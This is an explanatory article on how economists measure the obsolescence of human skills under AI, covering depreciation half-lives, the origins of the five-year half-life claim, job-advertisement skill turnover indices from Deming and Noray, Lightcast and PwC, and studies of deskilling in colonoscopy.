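# Measuring how fast human skills become obsolete under AI

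## What it means for a skill to become obsolete

Skill obsolescence is a fall in the market value of a skill that a worker still has. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) traces research on it back to Rosen's *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge* (1975). Most of that research belongs to human capital theory, which treats knowledge and skill as capital that people build up by learning and rent out to employers. Machines, software and new ways of organising work have made skills obsolete before. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the subject because it now does part of the work that programmers, doctors and clerks spent years learning to do.

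Researchers judge how fast skills become obsolete in four main ways. They track how the skills listed in job advertisements change, score occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up, estimate how much pay rises with experience, and test AI systems on real work tasks. Some of these methods measure what AI can do and others measure what has happened to workers, and much confusion comes from mistaking one for the other.

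### Obsolescence and atrophy

Economists have used "obsolescence" in different senses. Rosen divided the loss of a skill's value into obsolescence, which happens over calendar time as research advances or a new production method makes old know-how useless, and depreciation, which happens as a person ages and their health and mental capacity decline. Rosen also noted that a skill can lose value relative to newer skills without becoming less useful, if schools start teaching the next cohort something better.

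*The economics of skills obsolescence* (De Grip and Van Loo, 2002) treats obsolescence more broadly. Its literature review lists atrophy among the causes, alongside technological change and shifts in the structure of employment. Skill atrophy is a worker's loss of a skill through disuse, whatever its market value. Counting atrophy as obsolescence is reasonable when explaining why someone's earnings fell, but it causes problems for measurement because the two need different evidence. Testing workers can reveal atrophy, but only employers' behaviour can reveal obsolescence. For example, a test would have shown that a typesetter in 1990 could still set a page in metal type, but not that employers were no longer willing to pay for that skill.

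Colonoscopy is the opposite case. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had adopted such software for routine use, and counted only the colonoscopies that doctors did without it. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found no other direct evidence of lost skill in its search.

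Budzyń's team collected no data on pay or hiring, but three months of software use seems unlikely to have made unaided detection less valuable to clinics. Missed adenomas leave patients at greater risk of cancer, so clinics have the same reason as before to pay for doctors who are good at finding them. If the drop in detection is real, the doctors got worse at a skill that kept its market value.

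It is less certain that the drop is real, because the doctors were not randomly assigned and a change in the mix of patients or the season could have produced some of it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. The study measured the share of procedures that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which requires no laboratory result. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before they had the software and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance, with three doctors getting worse and three getting better.

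The two results conflict less than they seem to. Budzyń's team tested unaided work while the doctors were still using the software in other procedures, whereas Pedersen's team tested it once the doctors no longer had the software, so the loss may fade when doctors go back to working without it. The Norwegian trial was also small, and its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%.

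In theory, a skill can keep its market value for a long time while workers lose it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can route work through its employees or leave it to an AI system that outperforms them. Leaving it to the AI raises output today but erodes the employees' unaided skill. That skill keeps its value because the firm needs it when the AI fails and because other employers will pay for it. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback, which could make the skill obsolete. Greater capability alone does not reduce that need, and it gives firms a reason to build skill once workers can change employers. The paper has no wage data to support the model, so it shows only what could happen.

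### Depreciation rates and half-lives

The depreciation rate, *d*, is the share of its value that a skill loses in a year. If the loss is continuous and always proportional to what remains, a skill worth *V* today is worth *V*·e^(−*dt*) after *t* years. Setting that equal to half of *V* and solving for *t* gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / *d* ≈ 0.693 / *d*

If a skill adds $10,000 to a worker's yearly pay and *d* is 0.10, the skill adds $5,000 a year after one half-life of 6.9 years and $2,500 after nearly 14 years. If it instead loses 10% of its value in one step at the end of each year, the half-life is 6.6 years.

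Rosen reached that second figure in one of the earliest attempts to estimate *d*. From the earnings that white American men reported in the 1960 census, he inferred that knowledge lost at least about 10% of its value a year among college graduates and 15% among high school graduates. Those rates imply half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years, which Rosen called "implausibly small". He suspected that the data or his assumptions were at fault. His rate also combines the effects of ageing and obsolescence, because a single census can't be used to separate the effect of a man's age from that of when he was schooled. Later work tried to separate them. *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles*, which uses the 1983 Israeli census, attributes part of the loss to outdated schooling and finds that part larger in high-tech industries.

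Asking people directly gives a slower rate. In *When do skills become obsolete, and when does it matter?* (Allen and van der Velden, 2002), Dutch graduates rated on average almost a third of what they had learned in higher education as obsolete seven years after graduating. At a constant rate, that gives a *d* of just under 0.06 and a half-life of about 12 years. But the ratings had no relation to the graduates' wages, so whatever the graduates meant by "obsolete", it does not seem to have affected what employers paid them.

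The same formula can also express atrophy as a half-life. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fitted a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week to the Polish colonoscopy result, which gives a half-life of about 35 weeks for a doctor who hands all detection over to the software. They had only one before-and-after comparison to fit, which, as they acknowledge, left no data to test the curve. Even a perfect fit would describe doctors' detection skill and not what hospitals pay for it, so it makes no sense to compare the 35 weeks with Rosen's 6.6 years.

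All of these figures assume that a skill loses the same proportion of its value every year, but many skills probably don't. Knowledge of one software product, for example, can keep its value for a decade and then lose nearly all of it in the year that customers switch, so no half-life can describe its decline.

### Where the five-year half-life comes from

Consultants and corporate trainers tend to give every skill the same half-life, five years, which by the formula above is a depreciation rate of nearly 14% a year. *Why Its Time to Bring Learning to the C Suite* (2020), from the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group, put the average half-life of a skill at five years and calculated from this that a billion jobs would need reconfiguring within ten years. By 2023 BCG put the average below five years, and at two and a half years in some technical fields.

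The consultancy Deloitte (2017) had already told employers that the half-life of learned skills had fallen to about five years. Its report has endnotes, but none for that claim. A likely source for the figure is John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist at Xerox who co-chaired a Deloitte research centre. In a 2012 talk to educators, published as *Cultivating the Entrepreneurial Learner in the 21st Century* (2015), he told them to expect a half-life of about five years for "many" skills and gave no source. In TD Magazine's *John Seely Brown* (2013), he applied the figure to "a given skill" and pointed to his own book, *A New Culture of Learning*. By 2020 the figure was being applied to the average skill.

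The idea that knowledge has a half-life is much older and began with engineers. In the early 1960s, Time magazine reported an estimate that half of what a new engineering graduate knew would be obsolete in ten years. *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, on the recruiting news site ERE, traces the modern claim to a May 1969 article by a professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science, who estimated obsolescence from how quickly courses in five engineering programmes changed their names. A letter in *Letters to the Editor* (1969), from the journal of what is now the Association for Talent Development (ATD), identifies the article as Zelikoff's "On the Obsolescence and Retraining of Engineering Personnel". The letter welcomed the attempt to quantify the problem but questioned one of Zelikoff's interpretations.

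A course can change its name while most of its content stays the same, and neither name shows what an employer would pay the graduate. ERE has no document connecting Zelikoff's count to the five-year figure either, and says only that the change happened "somewhere along the way". The sources behind the figure therefore contain no measurement of a skill's price. The best scholarly support for five years is probably Rosen's two estimates on either side of it, 4.3 and 6.6, but Rosen did not believe them.

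Even a well-measured average would be a poor guide, because it would combine durable skills with short-lived ones, such as knowledge of last year's programming framework, and describe neither kind accurately. ERE cites an analysis of 80 million job postings in which seven of the ten most requested skills were durable ones, often "soft" skills, that employers ask for year after year.

### Tasks, occupations and the steps from capability to pay

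Skills are hard to count, so researchers mostly count tasks. A task is a piece of work with a result, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract clause. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers hire one person to do. A skill is what enables someone to do a task well. One skill usually serves several tasks, and most tasks draw on several skills.

The standard inventory is O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. It covers more than 900 occupations and relies heavily on questionnaires that people in those jobs fill in. Researchers measuring an occupation's exposure to AI usually start from its O*NET task list. The department updates the database a batch of occupations at a time, so the entry for a job that AI changed last year may be out of date. O*NET also doesn't record what employers would pay for the skill behind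 each task.

After an AI system becomes able to do a task, several things have to happen before a worker earns less for knowing how to do it. The table shows which of these steps each of the four measures takes its data from.

| Step | What changes | Measure with data from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do the task well enough | Benchmarks on work tasks; exposure scores that rest on judgement (exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially) |
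| Use at work | People or firms use AI for the task | Observed exposure, which counts a task only where records show people using AI for it |
| Hiring | Employers ask for other skills, or for fewer people | Skill turnover, the change in the mix of skills that advertisements for an occupation ask for |
| Employment | More or fewer people hold the job | None of the four; payroll records and household surveys count this |
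| Pay | Employers pay more or less for the skill | Return to experience, the percentage rise in pay that goes with one more year of work |

Obsolescence, as a fall in market value, belongs on the bottom row. The rows above it are at best early signs, and one step does not automatically lead to the next. Colonoscopy software is again an example. It can find polyps, and randomised trials led doctors to expect higher detection rates, but it made no measurable difference for the experienced half of the doctors in Pedersen's trial, whose rate was 26.7% with the software and 28.3% without it. Only the less experienced doctors improved, from 31.9% to 39.5%.

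Software engineering has moved further along. Singh and colleagues cite Google's figure that, as of 2026, AI generates about three-quarters of the company's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve it. This is a large change in use, but it doesn't show whether Google wants fewer engineers, engineers with different skills, or the same engineers at the same salary. Pay may change last, since many large employers set it by salary bands and by comparison with colleagues, which blunts the effect of any change in what one skill is worth. These changes can also happen in a different order. A firm that expects AI to take over a task next year may stop hiring for it now, before any of its employees have used AI for it.

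### Why nobody observes obsolescence directly

A used car has a price, and a buyer can compare this year's with last year's. Nobody sells a used skill. What the labour market does reveal is rent, the pay an employer gives for a year's use of everything a worker knows. Rosen wrote this as *y* = *R*·*h*, where *y* is earnings, *h* is the amount of knowledge the worker has, and *R* is the market price for the use of one unit of it. With several skills, pay becomes a sum:

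*y* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

Here each *h* is how much of a skill the worker has, and each *p* is what employers pay for a unit of it. A skill becomes obsolete when its *p* falls, and it atrophies when its *h* falls. A payslip shows only the total, so it can't be used on its own to tell which of the two lowered a worker's pay.

Learning at work makes it harder to measure skill loss from pay. Rosen first tried a model in which people learn only at school. It implies that earnings fall every year after graduation, but they rise for at least 15 years at every level of schooling, so people evidently learn at work and replace what they lose. Each year of a career then has at least two unknowns, what the worker gained and what the worker lost, and only one observation, the worker's pay. Rosen had to assume a particular form of learning, and even then he could not pin down the rate of loss, because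 a worker who forgets and learns fast has the same earnings path as one who does both slowly. His rates of 10% and 15% are the lowest that fit the data, and many higher rates fit just as well if people learn quickly enough. Estimates from the return to experience have the same problem. The other three measures avoid it only because they don't use prices.

Even an accurate measure of a skill's price would not show how the people who have it are doing, because they move between tasks. Deming and Noray model careers that differ in how quickly new tasks replace old ones. Practice makes a worker better at a task, but in a fast-changing career the task soon disappears and the worker starts the next one from scratch, so experience adds less to pay. They find this pattern in American data, where graduates in computer science, engineering and business have their largest earnings lead over other graduates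 at the start of their careers, and the lead then shrinks quickly.

They also find that these graduates leave jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). People who score one standard deviation above average on an aptitude test are 5 percentage points more likely than average scorers to work in STEM at age 24, but no more likely by 40. The most able move to jobs where what they learn keeps its value longer. College graduates' earnings grow rapidly with age in every field. A skill can therefore lose its market value in the occupation where it was worth most while many of the people who have it earn more than ever in other jobs. A researcher who studies only those who stayed will miss them.

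How to interpret such a career depends on why the pay grew. *The obsolescence of skill* (2002) sets out two possibilities. If people earn more over time because they keep improving the same skills, obsolescence is the bad luck of demand shifting to skills that other people have. If they earn more because they are good at learning and adapting, their old skills fade as they pick up new ones, and the loss need not hurt them much. The Google engineers would be a fair test. Someone who no longer writes routine code by hand may still earn a good salary for knowing when the machine's version is wrong, which they learned by writing code by hand.

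## Skill turnover counted from job advertisements

Job advertisements list the skills employers want, so a skill that disappears from them has probably lost market value. Counting these disappearances at scale became possible after 2007, when the US firm Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast) began collecting advertisements from the web. Deming and Noray used its data to build a formula for skill turnover, which the consultancy PwC has since adopted. Lightcast publishes its own, similar index.

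### From advertisements to a score

Burning Glass gathered advertisements from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. Its software removed duplicates, matched each advertisement to an occupation and converted the wording into a list of standard skills, from vague ("problem-solving") to exact ("phlebotomy"). The average advertisement lists nine skills. Deming and Noray kept 22.7 million advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which list 15,003 different skills in total.

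They then took one occupation at a time. For each skill, they worked out what share of the occupation's advertisements named it in 2007 and what share named it in 2019. They took the difference, ignored whether it was a rise or a fall, and added up the differences for all skills:

skill change = Σ | share naming the skill in 2019 − share naming it in 2007 |

The sum includes skills that appear in only one of the two years, with a share of zero for the other.

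Employers also asked for more skills in 2019 than in 2007. According to Deming's *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (2020), the share of advertisements asking for at least one social skill rose from 57% to 68%, and the share asking for writing rose from 18% to 23%. If employers write longer advertisements for the same work, most shares rise and so does the sum. To correct for this, Deming and Noray multiply the sum by the ratio of the number of skills listed per advertisement in 2007 to the number in 2019.

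An invented occupation with only three skills shows the arithmetic. Suppose advertisements for claims clerks changed like this:

| Skill | Share in 2007 | Share in 2019 | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 80% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Typing | 50% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Spreadsheets | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.6 skills per advertisement | 2.0 skills per advertisement | 1.00 |

The differences add up to 1.00. The average number of skills per advertisement rose from 1.6 to 2.0, so the correction multiplies the sum by 1.6/2.0, giving the clerks a score of 0.80.

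When advertisements continue to list the same number of skills, half the score is roughly the number of skills per advertisement that employers have replaced. For example, if every advertisement for an occupation swaps one skill for another, the old skill's share falls by 1 and the new skill's share rises by 1, which gives a score of 2.

### Rises and falls count the same

Suppose employers start to ask for an AI drafting tool in 40% of the clerks' advertisements and change nothing else. The differences add up to 0.40. The total is the same if instead they only stop asking for typing, which 40% of the advertisements used to name.

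In an occupation whose advertisements list nine skills, the length-corrected score is 0.38 for adding the tool and 0.42 for dropping typing. The scores differ because adding the tool makes the advertisements longer and dropping typing makes them shorter, so the difference doesn't measure obsolescence.

When employers add the tool, clerks have something new to learn, but their existing skills may be worth as much as before, whereas a skill they already have has almost certainly lost value when employers drop typing. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. This matters for AI because an AI tool could raise the value of an occupation's old skills, replace them, or do some of each.

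Deming and Noray count old and new skills separately. They call a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become at most a fifth as frequent by 2019. They call it new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent since then. They admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary but report that others give similar results.

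### What changed between 2007 and 2019

The average score across occupations was 3.01. By the rule of thumb above, employers replaced about one and a half of the nine skills per advertisement, or a sixth of the list, in twelve years. Computer occupations scored 4.8, the highest of any broad group, and web developers alone scored 6.29. Drivers (1.27) and schoolteachers (1.64) scored among the lowest, although employers in licensed professions may not list new skills that training already covers.

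Deming and Noray compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city and found that about 29% of those from 2019 named at least one new skill. Among computer and mathematical jobs, the share was 47%. Requirements for specific software accounted for about a third of the overall change. Python and Revit, a program for designing buildings, were among the fastest-growing requirements, while the page-layout program QuarkXPress and the operating system Solaris had become obsolete.

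About 16% of the computer and mathematical job advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. An advertisement counts if even one of its skills became obsolete, so the share of all listed skills that became obsolete is much smaller. It would be perhaps 2% if every advertisement listed nine skills and each counted advertisement had one obsolete skill.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the five-year half-life. If demand for every skill halved every five years, employers would name each one only 19% as often after twelve years. That is just under Deming and Noray's cut-off of a fifth, so nearly every common skill of 2007 would count as old by 2019, and almost every 2007 advertisement would have listed one. Even among advertisements for computer jobs, only 16% did. Most of what employers asked for in 2007 was therefore still in demand in 2019. The comparison doesn't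 show how fast pay for those skills fell, because an employer can go on naming a skill while paying less for it.

About 41% of 2019 advertisements for computer and engineering jobs required a new skill, both at entry level and for jobs that called for twelve or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% at entry level to 24% for jobs that called for four or more years. This pattern underlies Deming and Noray's model of careers.

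### Adobe Flash

Adobe Flash, a program for putting animation and games on web pages, was on the obsolete list. After Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash, employers quickly lost interest in people who knew it. Horton and Tambe (2019), whom Deming and Noray cite, found that programmers' pay did not suffer, because the programmers soon picked up other technical skills.

In the pay equation, the price of Flash skills collapsed, and Flash programmers made up for it by acquiring other skills. A count of job advertisements would have detected that Flash became obsolete, but this didn't mean that Flash programmers were in trouble.

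The programmers were probably lucky that their general knowledge of programming carried over to the replacement tools and that employers still wanted programmers. A technology that lowered demand for programming as a whole would leave them fewer jobs to move to. Early on, though, the advertisements might look much the same in both cases, with some named tools disappearing and others taking their place.

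### "One third of its skills"

In *The Speed of Skill Change* (2025), Lightcast reports that a third of the skills in the average US job changed between 2021 and 2024, and that 75% changed for one job in four.

Lightcast starts with the same method as Deming and Noray. For each of 599 occupations, it computes the share of advertisements that name each of more than 32,000 skills at the two dates, then takes the absolute difference between the two shares. It gives extra weight to skills that command higher pay and to skills in demand across many occupations, adds up the weighted differences, and rescales the totals to a range of 0 to 100. Computer scientists score 94 and dishwashers 7. The average over all occupations is 32, which is the source of the "one third" figure.

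A score on such an index depends on the weights and on where Lightcast put the top of the scale, so a score of 32 does not mean that 32% of a job's skills changed. Suppose three occupations have weighted totals of 1, 2 and 6, and the largest defines 100. Their scores are 17, 33 and 100, with an average of 50. If the third occupation's total had been 12, the scores would be 8, 17 and 100 and the average 42, although the other two occupations changed just as much. Lightcast must use some other rule, since its top score is below 100, but its method note says only that it "normalized" the totals.

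Taking the scores literally also gives implausible results, such as computer scientists replacing 94% of their skills in three years. Lightcast's earlier edition put the change at 37% for 2016 to 2021, whereas Deming and Noray's scores imply that employers replaced about a sixth of the list between 2007 and 2019, a longer, overlapping period. The two samples differ, but not by enough to explain this gap if both figures measured the same thing.

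Some individual changes are also odd. By Lightcast's count, under 0.5% of advertisements for case workers, who help people get social services, asked for a "green" skill, and three years later 53% did. It seems more likely that the software began to label some common phrase as green than that half of these employers suddenly wanted knowledge of clean energy.

The same edition reports that AI was the biggest cause of change and that advertisements mentioning generative AI became 156 times more common between 2021 and 2024, though they started from almost nothing. In Lightcast's chart, each AI skill appears in no more than about 1% of all US advertisements, and a rise from zero to 1% adds 0.01 to an occupation's unweighted score. So AI requirements had a large effect on a few occupations and almost no direct effect on the typical one.

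### Why short comparisons look fast

Lightcast concludes that skill change is speeding up, because it was nearly as large in the three years from 2021 to 2024 (32 points) as in the previous five (37 points). That is 10.7 points per year against 7.4, an increase of 44%. But these yearly rates are comparable only if all of the measured change builds up over time, and some of it doesn't.

Sampling error alone can make an occupation's skills appear to change. Suppose an occupation has nine skills, and employers want each of them in exactly half of all jobs every year. If researchers collect 100 advertisements in each of two years, they might find a skill in 46 advertisements one year and 53 the next. The typical error in each count is about 5 advertisements, and the average gap between two such counts is 5.6 percentage points, or 0.056. Over nine skills, the gaps add up to a score of about 0.51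 on average, even though nothing has changed. The expected score is the same whether the two years are one year apart or twelve.

If there is also a real change, with a new tool gaining 5 percentage points every year, the true pace is a constant 0.05 a year, but the measured pace depends on the time between the two counts.

| Years between counts | Chance | Real change | Score | Score per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
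| 1 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.09 |

Skill turnover in this invented example looks about 45% faster when measured over three years instead of five. The similarity to Lightcast's 44% is a coincidence, but the example shows that shortening the comparison period can produce a gap of that size even when skills change at a steady pace.

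Lightcast has far more than 100 advertisements for most occupations, so small-sample errors are probably a minor part of its scores. Other kinds of variation don't shrink with more data. Different employers hire in different years, fashions in wording change, and the pandemic made hiring unusual in 2021. Some real changes also reverse, so they show up over a short period but cancel out over a longer one. All of these make skill turnover look faster per year in a three-year comparison than in a five-year one.

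A better test compares periods of equal length. Lightcast's earlier edition found annual change of 22% for 2019 to 2021, up from 19% for 2016 to 2018. That still suggests some acceleration, but much less than 44%, and the later period includes the pandemic. Another useful check would be to split a single year's advertisements at random into two halves and compute the score between them. Since the true change is zero, any score above zero would be due to chance.

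### "Twice as fast"

According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, which analysed over a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories, the skills employers want are changing twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. This gap is 75% larger than a year earlier.

PwC measured exposure by having its own specialists judge how well ten kinds of AI application can perform each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, then weighting the abilities by how much each occupation relies on them. It measures change with Deming and Noray's formula. In its worked example, one skill rises from 50 to 65 advertisements in 100 and another falls from 30 to 25, which gives 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. PwC's explanation omits the formula's correction for longer advertisements. If the calculation omitted it too, skills in exposed jobs would appear to change faster whenever advertisements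 for those jobs lengthened more than others did.

Even if the factor of two is accurate, it does not show that AI caused the difference. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, and the skills listed for desk jobs were already changing faster before generative AI. In Deming and Noray's figures for 2007 to 2019, financial specialists scored 3.75 and material movers, such as warehouse workers, scored 1.75, a ratio of just over two. The pattern has exceptions, such as lawyers, who scored only 2.53 despite being near the top of PwC's exposure ranking, but a twofold gap is about what one would expect without any recent effect of AI.

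The widening gap is better evidence, because a difference that has always existed can't explain an increase. We would still need to check that PwC sorted occupations the same way in both years. PwC updated its exposure scores to reflect newer AI, so if the previous edition used older scores, some occupations will have switched groups.

Counting only new skills gives a smaller difference. Risk & Insurance's *AI Is Reshaping U.S. Jobs and Skills, Creating a Two-Track Labor Market* reports PwC's finding that, in the US, an average of 433 new skills per occupation appeared between 2019 and 2025 in the most exposed quarter of jobs and 256 in the least exposed, a ratio of 1.7. These figures leave out skills that employers stopped asking for, so they don't measure obsolescence.

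### Do technical or low-skilled jobs change most?

Technical jobs change most by Deming and Noray's formula. But Tong, Wu and Evans (2025), in *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*, found the largest changes in farming, construction and transport, and the smallest in management, business and computing. They used data from the same company, covering 167 million advertisements for 721 occupations from 2010 to 2018.

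They object that the older formula treats all skills as equally different from one another. A programmer whose employer switches programming languages has to learn something close to what they already know. A food batchmaker, who makes food in large quantities for packaging, has to learn something much less familiar if the job begins to involve a database. The older formula gives both changes the same weight, and programmers score higher because their advertisements list many more skills.

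Tong and colleagues measured how far apart skills are using word2vec, a method that learns which words are related from the words that appear near them. They applied it to skills instead of words. It gives each of 15,182 skills a position in a 200-dimensional space, so that skills that tend to appear in the same advertisements end up close together. For each occupation, they averaged the positions of the 5% of skills that employers named most often in 2010, then did the same for 2018. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is zero if the average still points in the same direction.

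By Deming and Noray's formula, programmers changed much more than batchmakers, 7.453 against 2.708. By distance, batchmakers changed almost five times as much, 0.082 against 0.017. (The paper's text puts it at 144% more, which matches a different pair of figures that Tong and colleagues got by adding up the contributions of individual skills.)

Much of the reversal depends on whether a swap between similar skills counts as change. Suppose 40% of programmers' advertisements replace Java with Python, and 10% of batchmakers' advertisements replace a food-preparation skill with a database skill. If each skill is counted separately, the programmers score 0.8 and the batchmakers 0.2. If Java and Python are grouped as "programming", the same formula gives 0 for the programmers and still gives 0.2 for the batchmakers.

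Tong and colleagues did something similar with the real data in an earlier version of their paper, *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure* (2021). They sorted all the skills into six groups, such as programming, clerical work and health, and again added up absolute changes in shares. That also reversed Deming and Noray's ranking. The reversal can't be attributed to grouping alone, because they also divided by the number of skills listed instead of the number of advertisements, which removes the advantage of occupations with long skill lists.

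The newer measure may have the opposite bias. Replacing one skill out of five moves an average much further than replacing one out of fifty, so occupations with short skill lists will tend to get high scores. Consistent with this, an occupation's score has a correlation of −0.66 with its number of core skills (on a log scale), but only −0.13 with pay and about −0.2 with required education. Tong and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the largest single jump each occupation had to make, and lower-skilled jobs still changed more. That helps, but the scores are much more closely related to the number of skills than to pay.

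It's also uncertain how well distance measures the effort of learning. Workers move more often between occupations that are close together in the skill space, with a correlation of 0.28. In the 2021 version, Tong and colleagues also compared pairs of advertisements for the same occupation and found that pairs further apart in skills differed more in required schooling. From this they estimated that the batchmakers' change was equivalent to 51 days of schooling and the programmers' to 11, but the correlation behind those estimates was only 0.15.

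Deming and Noray's measure is closer to how many skills gained or lost demand, while the distance measure is closer to how much a worker would have to learn to keep up. Flash programmers, whose pay held up, would score high on the first and probably low on the second. A high distance score in a low-skilled job need not mean that any skill lost value. Tong and colleagues found that these jobs mostly became more demanding, and that the gap in skills between them and higher-skilled jobs narrowed. Card dealers, for example, added data skills but still need to know how to deal cards.

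Researchers disagree about which jobs change most. In *Occupational Skill Compositions and the Values of Skills*, Steffen used 200 million US advertisements from 2010 to 2020 and found that low- and medium-wage occupations changed more than high-wage ones. In *When jobs change*, Kelly, Redmond and Brosnan (2026) used about 70 million online vacancies from EU countries, Norway and the United Kingdom to compare 2019 with 2023, and found the reverse. STEM jobs changed most, and lower-skilled manual jobs changed least.

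The European study also links the advertisements to a survey of workers. Employees in fast-changing jobs were more likely to lack skills their work required. This is some evidence against the view that change in technical jobs is mostly an easy swap between similar skills, since easy swaps should leave few workers without the skills they need. It isn't conclusive, because people in technical jobs may be more aware of what they don't know. A skills deficit also differs from obsolescence, because a worker can fall behind on new requirements while employers pay as much as before for the worker's existing skills. Training reduced the deficits. Seminars and workshops worked best, while formal courses and on-the-job training did less on their own but helped in combination with other kinds of training.

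## What job advertisements miss or distort

A job advertisement records what an employer wants from a new recruit at the moment of hiring. It doesn't show what current staff do, what the recruit ends up doing, or whether anyone gets the job. Since 2023, AI has also helped to write advertisements, while possibly changing the work they describe. A change in the work or in how advertisements are written can raise the skill turnover score, and the score alone doesn't show which one did.

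### What employers leave out

When a firm trains its existing staff in a new skill, the training doesn't show up in job advertisements. *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* (Magrini, 2025) lists this among the gaps in the data Lightcast sells, along with employers who don't yet know what to ask for and employers who use buzzwords without a clear meaning. The retraining gap is probably large, since many more firms in the New York Fed's region report retraining workers in AI-exposed occupations than report cutting back on hiring them (*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, 2026).

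Some jobs also go to an acquaintance or an internal candidate without being advertised. Dodini and Smith point out in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that Lightcast's data contain too few jobs in farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. They also find that fewer than half of firms' typical advertisements ask for more than two years' experience, and very few firms ask for more than five, so a skill that takes fifteen years to acquire could lose much of its value without affecting the scores.

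Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board note, warn that the kinds of jobs employers post online probably differ from year to year, which makes long comparisons difficult. Some of the change that Deming and Noray measured between 2007 and 2019 may therefore come from employers who began advertising online during that period.

In licensed professions, training can change without any change in job advertisements. A hospital hiring a nurse asks for a nursing licence, and its advertisement can stay the same when nursing schools start to teach a new technique.

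A skill can also disappear from advertisements because everyone has it. Few employers now ask for office staff who can use email, although they would hardly hire someone who couldn't. A count of advertisements can't distinguish this kind of skill from one that has fallen out of use, such as QuarkXPress. In some jobs, AI skills may be disappearing from advertisements because they are now assumed. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change*, studied seven occupations in Singapore and the United States and found that explicit requests for AI skills fell in several of them between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. They suggest that AI is now built into the ordinary software of these jobs. But they counted only the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so an employer who switched from "machine learning" to "ChatGPT" would also be counted as no longer asking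 for AI skills.

Job advertisements are weakest on pay, which defines obsolescence. Liu and Webber left pay out of their study because advertisements contain so little good information on it. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, 58% of advertisements in Britain mention pay. But few advertisements anywhere show how much an individual skill adds to pay.

### Advertisements drafted by AI

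The best evidence on AI-written advertisements comes from an experiment on a website where employers hire people for remote work. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, studied 181,962 employers who started to post their first job there in June and July 2023. The site offered a random group of them help from AI, and about 75% of that group accepted. They typed a sentence or two about the job and received a full, editable draft with a list of skills.

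Employers who were offered AI help with writing a job advertisement were more likely to finish and publish it (30%, compared with 25% in the control group) and spent 4.5 minutes on it instead of 8. The median advertisement grew from 56 words to 88, but the average hardly changed because the AI also shortened the longest ones. Of these advertisements, 15.7% led to a hire within two weeks, compared with 19.2% in the control group. The total number of hires was no higher, despite the extra advertisements.

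Wiles and Horton give two reasons. The first is that some of the additional advertisements came from employers less intent on hiring. Employers in the AI group interviewed fewer applicants per advertisement (1.3 against 1.6), and Wiles says in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* that some only wanted to see who was available. The second is that the AI drafts were more generic, so they were worse at attracting the right person. The 2025 version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, reaches the same conclusions with slightly different estimates.

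For measuring skill turnover, the important result is what happened to the skill lists. The average length was the same in both groups, but this hides differences between types of work:

| Type of work | Skills listed, control group | Skills listed, AI offered |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.47 | 4.77 |
| Design | 4.81 | 5.07 |
| Writing | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| Administration | 4.84 | 4.40 |

Suppose a researcher compared administrative advertisements from before and after the tool. If the average advertisement listed 0.44 fewer skills, the absolute changes in the share of advertisements listing each skill would add up to at least 0.44, or 0.48 after Deming and Noray's correction for length. In their data, the average occupation took almost two years to change that much, and its advertisements listed nearly twice as many skills as the administrative ones. Part of the difference between the two periods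 may come from the extra employers the tool brought in, but all of it could arise without any change in what administrators do.

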